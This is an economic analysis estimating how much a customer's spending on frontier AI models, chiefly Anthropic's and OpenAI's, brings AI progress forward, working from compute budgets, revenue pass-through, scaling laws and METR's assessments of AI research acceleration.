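Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, according to You. If serving customers took between a quarter and a third of that, research took $26 billion to $29 billion a year. The main uncertainty is how Anthropic used the $5 billion of short-term compute in that quarter's bill, which is equivalent to $20 billion a year. If all of it went to serving customers, research took at most $19 billion a year.

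If OpenAI splits its 2026 compute commitments of about $50 billion evenly between research and other uses, as it did with its compute in 2025, research gets about $25 billion this year. No figure for the 2026 split is available, so the estimate ranges from $20 billion to $30 billion, based on a research share of 40 to 60 percent. If OpenAI's spending triples steadily over the year, the annual average equals the rate in mid-July, so it is reasonable to add this estimate to Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

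Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each use, but not how much they spend. Its figures for the end of 2025 imply that the three had at most about twice as much capacity as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their share of spending is probably smaller now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world total and companies that own their chips don't pay the profit margin included in rental prices. SpaceXAI, which Epoch AI ranks fifth in 2025, has since rented some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so counting those chips under SpaceXAI as well would inflate the total.

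| Developer | Basis for the estimate | Research compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 | $27 billion | $19 billion to $29 billion |
| OpenAI | Commitments for 2026 and the split in 2025 | $25 billion | $20 billion to $30 billion |
| Google | Guess from its share of chips | $20 billion | $10 billion to $35 billion |
| Meta | Guess from its share of chips | $10 billion | $5 billion to $20 billion |
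| SpaceXAI | Guess from its share of chips | $5 billion | $2 billion to $8 billion |
| Total, rounded | | $90 billion | $60 billion to $120 billion |

MiniMax and Z.ai would add less than 1 percent at their 2025 spending rates. Larger Chinese developers such as Alibaba would add more, but they don't publish comparable figures.

The total is an annual rate for the third quarter of 2026. If recent growth continues, it will be three or four times as large a year later. With a total of $90 billion, $10 million of research spending saves 58 minutes, compared with 1 hour 45 minutes at the round figure of $50 billion.

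### Money that Anthropic may not need yet

One argument for a low pass-through is that Anthropic already has $131 billion in the bank, so one more customer's payment hardly changes what it can afford next year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company has contracted to pay $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the 12 months after September 30. With no revenue at all, it could pay that and still have about $60 billion for salaries and other costs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $62 billion before fees.

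Anthropic can also get chips without paying for them upfront. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the loans. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Five data centre projects raised another $15.2 billion against future rent. Lenders arranged much of this money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so the new revenue can't have persuaded them.

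Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than its compute spending. Rijo reports that third-quarter revenue rose twelvefold from $1.4 billion a year earlier, while compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. According to Globaia, the evaluator METR studied why Anthropic's research had sped up and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Large training runs, at least, don't seem to have grown as fast as sales. A chip shortage could also explain this, so Anthropic might have spent more of the extra revenue on compute if it could have bought more.

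Pass-through is probably lower still at Google, which can pay for AI research with its advertising income. But the large technology companies now have less cash to spare. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projects that the combined capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle will exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Google may then have to borrow to fund part of its expansion, and API revenue would reduce the amount it needs to borrow. OpenAI has no comparable source of income and spent far more than it earned in 2025, so an extra dollar of revenue probably matters more there.

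### Take-or-pay contracts and the delay

Under a take-or-pay contract, a buyer pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it all. Kahn reports that Anthropic will owe much of its cloud spending regardless of how much customers use its models. But many of those customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Suppose a developer has agreed to pay a fixed $100 million a year for chips and plans to use $60 million worth for research. A new customer pays $10 million a year, and serving it takes $2 million worth of chip time. If the developer has no spare capacity, research drops to $58 million worth until the developer rents more chips. If the customer leaves, research gets the chip time back at no extra cost. The customer's money can't increase research compute until the developer signs a contract for more chips.

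Some of Anthropic's contracts are less rigid. By November 2 it had signed commitments of $895.4 billion, and AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of this is for arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. If revenue falls short of expectations, Anthropic can give up this kind of capacity first.

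The time between signing a contract and using the chips also varies.

| Capacity | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already running | The SpaceX deal, disclosed in May 2026, with capacity arriving in May and June | Weeks |
| New chips and data centres | The $50 billion programme announced in November 2025, with the first chips arriving by August 2026 and more in stages over about a year | Nine months to two years |
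| Capacity for later years | Contracts for $125 billion to $150 billion, which Forlini reports begin between 2028 and 2031 | Two years or more |

A sale also has to appear in the developer's forecasts before it can affect a contract. Suppose a customer who signs up today leads the developer to lease slightly more data centre space next summer, and the chips start running 15 months later. The customer's payments can't speed up AI progress through that lease until the autumn of 2028.

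Existing contracts don't completely fix next year's budget, though. If Anthropic kept quadrupling its compute spending every year, it would spend about $100 billion in the 12 months after September, $30 billion more than it had contracted by November 10. Revenue could still influence that $30 billion. Anthropic also added commitments for those 12 months between its amended filings of November 2 and November 10, raising the amount due from $69.8 billion to $70.7 billion.

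### Bills that customers eventually have to pay

Over several years, Anthropic's cash looks much less plentiful. In its November 10 filing, the company projected that $451.6 billion of the commitments will come due before the end of 2030. In the third quarter, its revenue ran at $68 billion a year, and its costs other than compute ran at about $23 billion, excluding a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. If neither changed, it would have $45 billion a year for compute, or about $190 billion by the end of 2030. With its cash and the money from the planned share sale, it would have roughly $380 billion, about $70 billion less than it needs for those commitments.

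Anthropic therefore needs more revenue, more outside money or fewer chips. In its prospectus, it writes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments that the stated total leaves out, so the gap could be larger. If money runs short, a customer who keeps paying until 2030 helps Anthropic keep contracts it might otherwise cancel. Nearly all of the revenue left from that customer after serving costs could then go to research compute.

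Some of the outside money also depends on revenue. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets. A single customer is unlikely to decide whether Anthropic meets a target, but the amount at stake is large. Suppose revenue is equally likely to land anywhere in a $60 billion range around the target. An extra $10 million of revenue then has a 1 in 6,000 chance of lifting the total over the target, which is worth $5 million of funding on average. It is worth less if Anthropic could easily replace Google's money.

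The Broadcom notes suggest that replacing it could be expensive. They let Anthropic defer rent on chips at 9 percent interest, which it adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. A dollar of rent deferred for five years would cost $1.54. A company that expected to have spare money would have little reason to arrange this, though Anthropic may just want insurance against a bad year.

Investors also limit how far compute spending can exceed sales. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a report that demand for OpenAI's shares fell after it spent heavily on compute, while Anthropic benefited from its restraint. Higher revenue therefore lets a developer spend more without alarming investors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's expected value in prediction markets fell by only about 4 percent when its third-quarter growth slowed, partly because prices already reflected some of the bad news.

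Developers size their computing contracts to the demand they expect, so a predictable customer probably has more effect than one who may leave next month. Anthropic offers discounts to companies that commit to minimum spending over several years. By June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future business, which is just over 1 percent of the computing commitments Anthropic reported in November. The rest of those commitments depend on sales forecasts. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months, so a company of that size may well be named in a forecast.

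If a developer always spent the same share of its revenue on compute, its marginal pass-through would equal its average. But Anthropic aims to increase its revenue per dollar of compute, according to Forlini. If it succeeds, its compute spending will grow more slowly than its revenue, and its marginal pass-through could be below the current average even in the long run.

### Safety's share of research compute

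Some research compute also goes to AI safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a breakdown of its research compute for one week, July 13 to 20. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent and research driven by AI used about 12 percent.

R includes safety research, so leaving that research out means subtracting it from both R and a customer's contribution, x. If developers divide an extra dollar the same way as the rest of their budgets, both shrink by 6 percent and x/R stays the same. If none of the extra dollar goes to safety, the time saved is 6 percent higher, and if a fifth does, it is 15 percent lower. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about pass-through.

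The 12 percent shouldn't be deducted either, since chips that run AI researchers are still being used for research. This use will probably grow. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also relays Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6 percent doesn't measure the company's overall effort on safety. A single week may also be unrepresentative, because starting or finishing a large training run could change every share.

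### A range for pass-through

A reasonable central value for p is 0.3. Anthropic added 50 cents of research compute per extra dollar of leftover revenue between 2025 and 2026, and multiplying this by the roughly 60 percent of the growth assumed to depend on revenue gives 0.3. The 60 percent is a guess. Investors and lenders would have paid for some of the growth anyway, but they would hardly have supported a research budget of $27 billion a year at a company whose sales had stayed at $4.5 billion.

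The low value, 0.05, suits a one-off payment to a developer with plenty of cash, or a payment to Google. The high value, 1, suits a customer whose lasting payments help a developer that would otherwise have to cut back. Pass-through could exceed 1 if revenue attracts a lot of new capital and the developer spends it quickly, but Anthropic's large cash balance makes that unlikely for now. In the central case, a $10 million API bill that leaves $6.5 million after serving costs adds about $2 million to the research compute budget, with a range of about $300,000 to $6.5 million.

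The most useful evidence would come from an unexpected change in revenue unrelated to research, such as a developer losing several large customers in a dispute. Suppose such a dispute leaves Anthropic with $4 billion less revenue after serving costs than it expected. If it then spends $2 billion less on research compute than planned over the next two or three years, pass-through is about 0.5. If it keeps to its plan by drawing down its cash, pass-through is close to zero.

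## How much time extra compute saves

The formulas x/R and s/g use dollar amounts to convert the money that reaches research compute into time saved. But algorithms improve quickly even when budgets don't grow, so counting chips and algorithms directly usually gives a smaller estimate of the time saved by a customer who keeps spending.

### From one percent to a number of days

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text over and over. Its error, which researchers call the loss, falls along a smooth curve as the developer uses more training compute, C. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law and often write it as

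loss = L + k / C^b

Here L is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes.

If b is 0.15, doubling the compute removes about 10 percent of the error above L, whether spending rises from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. If that error starts at 100, successive doublings bring it to 90, 81 and 73. Equal percentage increases in compute therefore reduce the error by roughly equal amounts, and each additional dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

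Developers' compute is already growing, so an extra 1 percent saves the time they would have taken to add it anyway. If compute grows fivefold a year, its natural logarithm rises by 1.61 a year. A lasting 1 percent increase raises the logarithm by 0.00995, which would take 0.0062 years, or about 2.3 days, at that rate. The constant b cancels because it scales the gain from the extra compute and the year's progress equally.

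Extra compute saves less time when algorithms are improving. If better algorithms also make compute three times as effective each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and its natural logarithm rises by 2.71. An extra 1 percent of chips still raises the logarithm by the same amount, but the industry's normal growth now produces that increase in 1.3 days.

That figure assumes the better algorithms would have arrived on the same dates without the extra chips. Developers find many of them by running experiments, though, and experiments need chips. Let e be the percentage by which a lasting 1 percent increase in compute eventually improves algorithms. Then

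days saved = 3.63 × (1 + e) / (growth of compute + growth of algorithms)

where both growth rates are natural logarithms and 3.63 is 365 times the logarithm of 1.01. With e at zero, the formula gives 1.3 days. If compute is the only thing that drives algorithms, fivefold growth in compute produces threefold growth in efficiency, which makes e equal to 1.10/1.61, or 0.68. The answer is then 2.3 days again, because the extra chips speed up both kinds of progress in proportion.

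### Growth rates in late 2026

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. Multiplying the two growth rates (3.5 × 1.49) gives 5.2, which is consistent with the fivefold growth in compute.

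Nobody publishes a comparable series for research spending alone, so this estimate uses growth in total compute spending, which is fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If research keeps its share of spending and chips keep improving by 49 percent a year, research compute grows 4.5-fold to sixfold a year. A lasting 1 percent increase in research compute then saves 2.0 to 2.4 days, before counting better algorithms. If chip rental prices stop falling, as they did in 2026, research compute grows only as fast as spending, and the same increase saves 2.6 to 3.3 days.

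Growth in training compute may slow soon. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach the longest worthwhile run, about nine months, around 2027. If nothing replaced that source of growth, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and 1 percent more compute would save 2.9 days. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Once frontier developers can no longer take chips from other users, their compute can't grow much faster than that. At that rate, 1 percent more compute would save 4.0 days.

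Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three. Epoch AI's older estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold in *The Price of Progress* (2025), but they used the prices of running open models, so their figure measures efficiency gains in running models more directly than in training them.

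Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated 3.5-fold from the length of tasks that models can complete, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. A newsletter post from Epoch AI reviews the literature and estimates tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Its author includes training after the main run, which older estimates mostly miss, and warns that the number might change from one day to the next.

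| Yearly gain from algorithms | Days saved by 1 percent more compute if algorithms don't depend on it |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 |
| 2-fold, the low end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold, Whitfill and colleagues | 1.3 |
| 10-fold, Epoch AI's best guess | 0.9 |
| 50-fold, the high end of Epoch AI's interval | 0.7 |

The table uses fivefold growth in compute throughout. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty-five, but this changes the time saved by a factor of only about 2.4, because the formula uses logarithms. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute affects the time saved by about as much.

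### Where better algorithms come from

Some measured algorithmic progress comes from using more compute. The best evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM when trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale.

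Between those two points, the transformer's advantage grew by about 0.42 percent for each 1 percent of extra compute. If the same held at larger scales, fivefold annual growth in compute would make an unchanged design look about twice as efficient each year. The study's own estimate for frontier models is 2.23-fold a year, with most of the gain coming from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

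Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been far smaller if compute had stayed flat. That would bring the time saved by 1 percent more compute closer to 2.3 days. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out improvements in data.

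Data may be the bigger source of software progress. The Epoch AI post suggests that most of this progress comes from cleaner and better-targeted training text, much of it written by other models. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger model's outputs. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and used 3 percent of the compute. Generating synthetic data takes compute, so having more of it helps. Developers also pay people to write examples and build practice tasks, and extra compute does little to speed up that work.

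### How far researchers can replace chips

If skilled staff could make up for missing experiments, extra compute would matter less. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. Tadepalli uses a version by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

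With these exponents, 10 percent more research compute speeds up software progress by 4.4 percent, and 10 percent more labour speeds it up by 5.4 percent. Other authors choose different exponents.

| Model | Power on labour | Power on compute | Extra labour needed if research compute halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, which Whitfill and colleagues use | 0.67 | 0.33 | 41 percent |
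| Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses | 0.55 | 0.45 | 76 percent |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 percent |

The equal weights are close to an assumption in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). All three rows use a Cobb-Douglas function, which has the weakness of always letting more of one input make up for less of the other. If researchers couldn't work without a minimum number of experiments, no amount of labour would compensate for halving the chips.

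Direct measurements are rare, but METR tried one on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Two frequent contestants' accounts of their work implied that each 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then gave AI agents the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let them try to beat it in six expensive runs.

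GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the code more cheaply than people could until spending reached a few thousand dollars. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, which suggests that chips become the main expense when AI supplies the labour. However, METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed because they had constant access to four servers full of H100s. A developer that had to ration chips would manage with fewer experiments.

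### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled every seven months.

In their model, effective training compute determines the time horizon, and experiments determine how fast algorithms improve. The model allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiments. If developers also keep the same split of compute between training and experiments, growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in research compute, so halving one halves the other. This is the case in the conversion where algorithms depend entirely on compute and 1 percent more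 compute is worth 2.3 days.

The authors tested part of the model by comparing different sizes of two openly available model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but were trained with different amounts of compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each group, and 95 percent after a correction for models that used their compute inefficiently. The slope was 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37 percent. The authors don't regard this as decisive, since it comes from only two families and the curve may flatten for the largest models.

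The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. If the old trend simply continued, models would complete month-long tasks 50 percent of the time in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033. The slowdown would delay an 80 percent success rate on these tasks by seven years. If returns to compute diminish in the way the flattening suggests, even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

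Under a slowdown, a lasting 1 percent would save more time, for instance 5.2 days if research compute merely doubled each year.

The main objection is that the model leaves out researchers, and also the possibility that AI does enough research to speed up progress on its own. The authors tested the first omission by adding human staff to the model, using a figure of 1.6-fold annual growth at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then cuts growth in time horizons by 45 percent instead of 50, which implies that compute drives about 90 percent of the growth and that 1 percent saves 2.0 days. But with the same inputs, the model predicts that algorithms improve only about 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold, while the authors measured 3.5-fold. If something other than compute and staff accounts for the difference, the saving drops to 1.7 days.

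### Checking the conversion against 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models' time horizons reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Part of the acceleration was already visible in January, when METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, counting only models since 2023.

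If time horizons still grew in proportion to compute, shortening their doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require research compute to grow about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's compute spending has grown that fast, so something besides the number of chips must explain at least part of the speedup.

The slope of 0.454 provides a direct check on the number of days. It means that one percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent. At the old pace, models took 1.4 days to improve that much, close to the 1.3 days from the general formula. At the new pace, they take 0.7 days. The slope comes from models that predate most of the recent methods, so the 0.7-day figure could be far off.

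METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the same conclusion. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their figures. On Anthropic's capability index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

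In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected AI to take over a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

Outsiders can't check METR's attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. There are at least two other explanations.

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models also suddenly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by practising on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so the company may have had the same one-off gain a year later. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which supports this reading. But a one-off jump shouldn't keep growing,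 and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but credits AI with less than half of it. If AI makes researchers several times more productive and Anthropic expands research compute by the same factor, then under Greenblatt's formula 55 percent of the gain comes from labour and 45 percent from compute. Applying the labour share to METR's 80 percent leaves AI with 44 percent of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments also use chips. The argument is weaker if Anthropic couldn't get that many extra chips at a reasonable price, and in 2026 it was paying a large premium for short-term compute.

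The disagreement affects estimates of how much compute limits research. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a near doubling of progress from labour alone rules out the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck, although chips could still become the limit later. If Tadepalli is right, labour alone did not cause the near doubling, and the case against a bottleneck is much weaker. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

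Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of overall AI progress. Algorithms account for only part of that progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling output with the same chips takes four times the labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. The required speedup would be lower if research compute also grew faster than before. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

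### What faster progress does to one percent

Extra compute saves less time when progress is faster, because the industry would have made the same gain sooner anyway. Before the acceleration, when compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved 3.5-fold, 1 percent more compute saved 1.3 days if algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute. That falls to 0.7 days if progress is 1.9 times as fast, and to 0.9 days if it is 1.4 times as fast. If 1 percent more compute also improves algorithms by 0.31 percent, as Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI imply, those two figures rise to 0.9 and 1.2 days.

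A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is therefore that a lasting 1 percent increase in research compute saves 1 day, with a range of 0.7 to 2.3 days. The top of the range applies if compute drives nearly all algorithmic progress and the recent acceleration fades. The increase would cost $900 million a year, 1 percent of the estimated $90 billion research total, and would have to keep growing with the industry. If we count only dollars and spending quadruples each year, s/g gives 2.6 days, more than twice the central estimate.

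x/R still gives the time saved by a single payment if developers reach the level just after they spend the money. If they reach it later, the saving shrinks faster than budgets grow. At the current $90 billion a year of research spending, $10 million saves 58 minutes. If developers reach the level a year after the payment, it saves 15 minutes if only budgets matter and they quadruple, but 4 minutes if effective compute grows fifteenfold without help from the experiments the money paid for.

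The cause of an acceleration also affects how much of the benefit lasts. Suppose extra compute puts developers one day ahead in March, and the pace of progress doubles in June because a new data centre opens. The lead shrinks to half a day, since everyone now covers the same ground in half the time. If instead the pace doubles because models have become good enough to do research, developers reach that point a day early, so the acceleration also starts a day early and they keep the full day's lead. METR's 80 percent suggests that the second case is closer to the truth, so money spent before an acceleration may keep more of its value than the fading formula implies, though money spent afterwards still saves fewer days.

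### Leaders and followers

The conversion treats the frontier developers' research as shared, which is only partly true. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up its competitors, so it evidently believes it has ideas they lack.

If developers share nothing and Anthropic is ahead, an extra $10 million of research spending at Anthropic brings the next level forward by 3 hours 15 minutes, given its estimated research budget of $27 billion a year. The same amount brings it forward by 58 minutes for the pool. At a follower, it saves no time by this measure, because the leader still reaches that level first, on the same date.

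A customer rarely knows which developer will be ahead in two years. OpenAI's models led after the 2024 jump, by nostalgebraist's account, and Anthropic's have since overtaken them. If each developer's chance of leading equals its share of research spending, Anthropic has a 30 percent chance, and 30 percent of 3 hours 15 minutes is 58 minutes. Accounting for uncertainty about the leader therefore gives the pooled figure again.

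Followers need much less compute than the leader did to reach the same capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute required for a given capability halves every two months. A developer six months behind would need about an eighth of what the leader used. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The sixtyfold figure shouldn't be used in the conversion for frontier progress, because followers can copy methods and learn from the leader's outputs. It matters to people worried about the spread of dangerous abilities, since money paid to a follower can help it acquire them sooner even when it does nothing for the frontier.

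### Earlier arrival of what?

The time that extra compute saves depends on the skill being measured. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, although it had little early data for that test. One percent more compute may therefore bring a programming milestone forward by less than a day, but a milestone in a slower-moving skill by several days.

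The time saved also depends on the reliability required. In the slowdown forecast, models reach 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks later than they reach 50 percent. Compute is growing more slowly by then, so the same 1 percent would save more time.

At the present pace, models would complete month-long software tasks with 50 percent reliability around September 2027. A working month is about 167 hours, and going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings at 3.6 months each. Money spent today that funds new data centre space 15 months from now would come too late to affect that date, but it could still bring forward anything that would otherwise take until 2028 or longer.

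## The whole calculation for three sizes of customer

With central values for every factor, an application that spends $10 million on a frontier model brings AI progress forward by a little under two minutes. The same calculation gives a few thousandths of a second for a person with a chatbot subscription and about six hours for a year's spending by one of Anthropic's largest customers. All three figures could be several times too high or too low.

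### The three customers

The first customer pays $20 a month, or $240 a year. According to Sacra, about 40 million customers who each spend less than $100,000 a year account for 26 percent of Anthropic's revenue. That is about $9.2 billion, or about $230 per customer, so the first customer is close to the average small customer.

The application is a hypothetical research assistant that spends $10 million a year on API calls. Elicit, which helps researchers review scientific papers, is a real product of this kind, but the $10 million isn't an estimate of its spending. Ought, the lab that built Elicit, explained in 2022 how such a tool can split a question into many small ones. To find out whether a study was double-blind, the tool might ask a model whether each paragraph mentions a placebo. If checking one paper takes 20 requests, each with 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the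 check costs 40 cents at the price of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, and $10 million pays for checking 25 million papers.

The largest customer is one of Anthropic's top five. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that those five supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue in that period was $33.2 billion, so they paid an average of $1.7 billion each, or $2.2 billion at a yearly rate. That is about $41 million a week, which *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives as Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2023.

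Two customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the prospectus. Anthropic hasn't named them, but the article reports that some investors guess they were the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic has since become less dependent on its biggest customers. The top five supplied 21 percent of revenue in the third quarter, which implies about 29 percent in the first half if the same five companies led throughout.

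### The factors and the results

The table uses the ranges from the earlier sections for the margin, pass-through, research spending and the value of 1 percent more compute. For the chip response, it uses the range for a few months to two years after the payment.

The net-new share has its own range, from 0.1 to 0.9. A share of 0.1 fits a product with a five-year life that rivals would have matched within six months, and 0.3 fits one they would have matched after 18 months. A share of 0.9 fits a use of AI that hardly anyone else would have tried.

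| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-new share, n | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Margin after serving, m | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Pass-through, p | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chip response, c | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Part of the bill that adds to research | 0.06 percent | 2.9 percent | 54 percent |
| Research spending per year, R | $120 billion | $90 billion | $60 billion |
| Days saved by a lasting 1 percent more research compute | 0.7 | 1 | 2.3 |
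| **One-off payment** | | | |
| $240 | 0.04 milliseconds | 2.5 milliseconds | 68 milliseconds |
| $10 million | 1.6 seconds | 1 minute 42 seconds | 47 minutes |
| $2.2 billion | 6 minutes | 6 hours 16 minutes | 7.2 days |
| **Sustained spending, growing with research budgets** | | | |
| $240 a year | 0.007 milliseconds | 0.7 milliseconds | 43 milliseconds |
| $10 million a year | 0.3 seconds | 28 seconds | 30 minutes |
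| $2.2 billion a year | 1 minute | 1 hour 43 minutes | 4.5 days |

Research spending is highest in the low column because a fixed sum saves less time when research costs more.

For the $10 million customer, the central case works out as follows.

| Step | Multiplication | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Money that frontier developers wouldn't otherwise have received | $10,000,000 × 0.3 | $3,000,000 |
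| After the cost of serving the customer | $3,000,000 × 0.65 | $1,950,000 |
| Added to the research compute budget | $1,950,000 × 0.3 | $585,000 |
| Spent on additional chip time | $585,000 × 0.5 | $292,500 |

Dividing $292,500 by $90 billion a year gives 0.00000325 years, or 102 seconds, compared with 58 minutes if the whole bill reached research.

Sustained spending of $292,500 a year is 0.000325 percent of the research total. A lasting 1 percent increase in that total saves one day, so this spending saves 0.000325 days, or 28 seconds.

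A customer who keeps paying saves less time than one who pays once, because the one-off figure assumes that developers reach the level just after the customer spends the money, when it has its greatest effect. A sustained customer spends most of the money months or years before developers reach the level, so much of its effect is gone by then.

But if research budgets quadruple every year, the one-off payment's 102 seconds shrink to 26 for a level that developers reach a year after the payment, and to 6 for one they reach after two years. The sustained customer saves 28 seconds at every later level, provided that its bill quadruples too, to $40 million next year and $160 million the year after. Anthropic's existing customers have recently increased their spending even faster. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year ago now pay about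 nine times as much in total, though few companies could keep up that growth for long.

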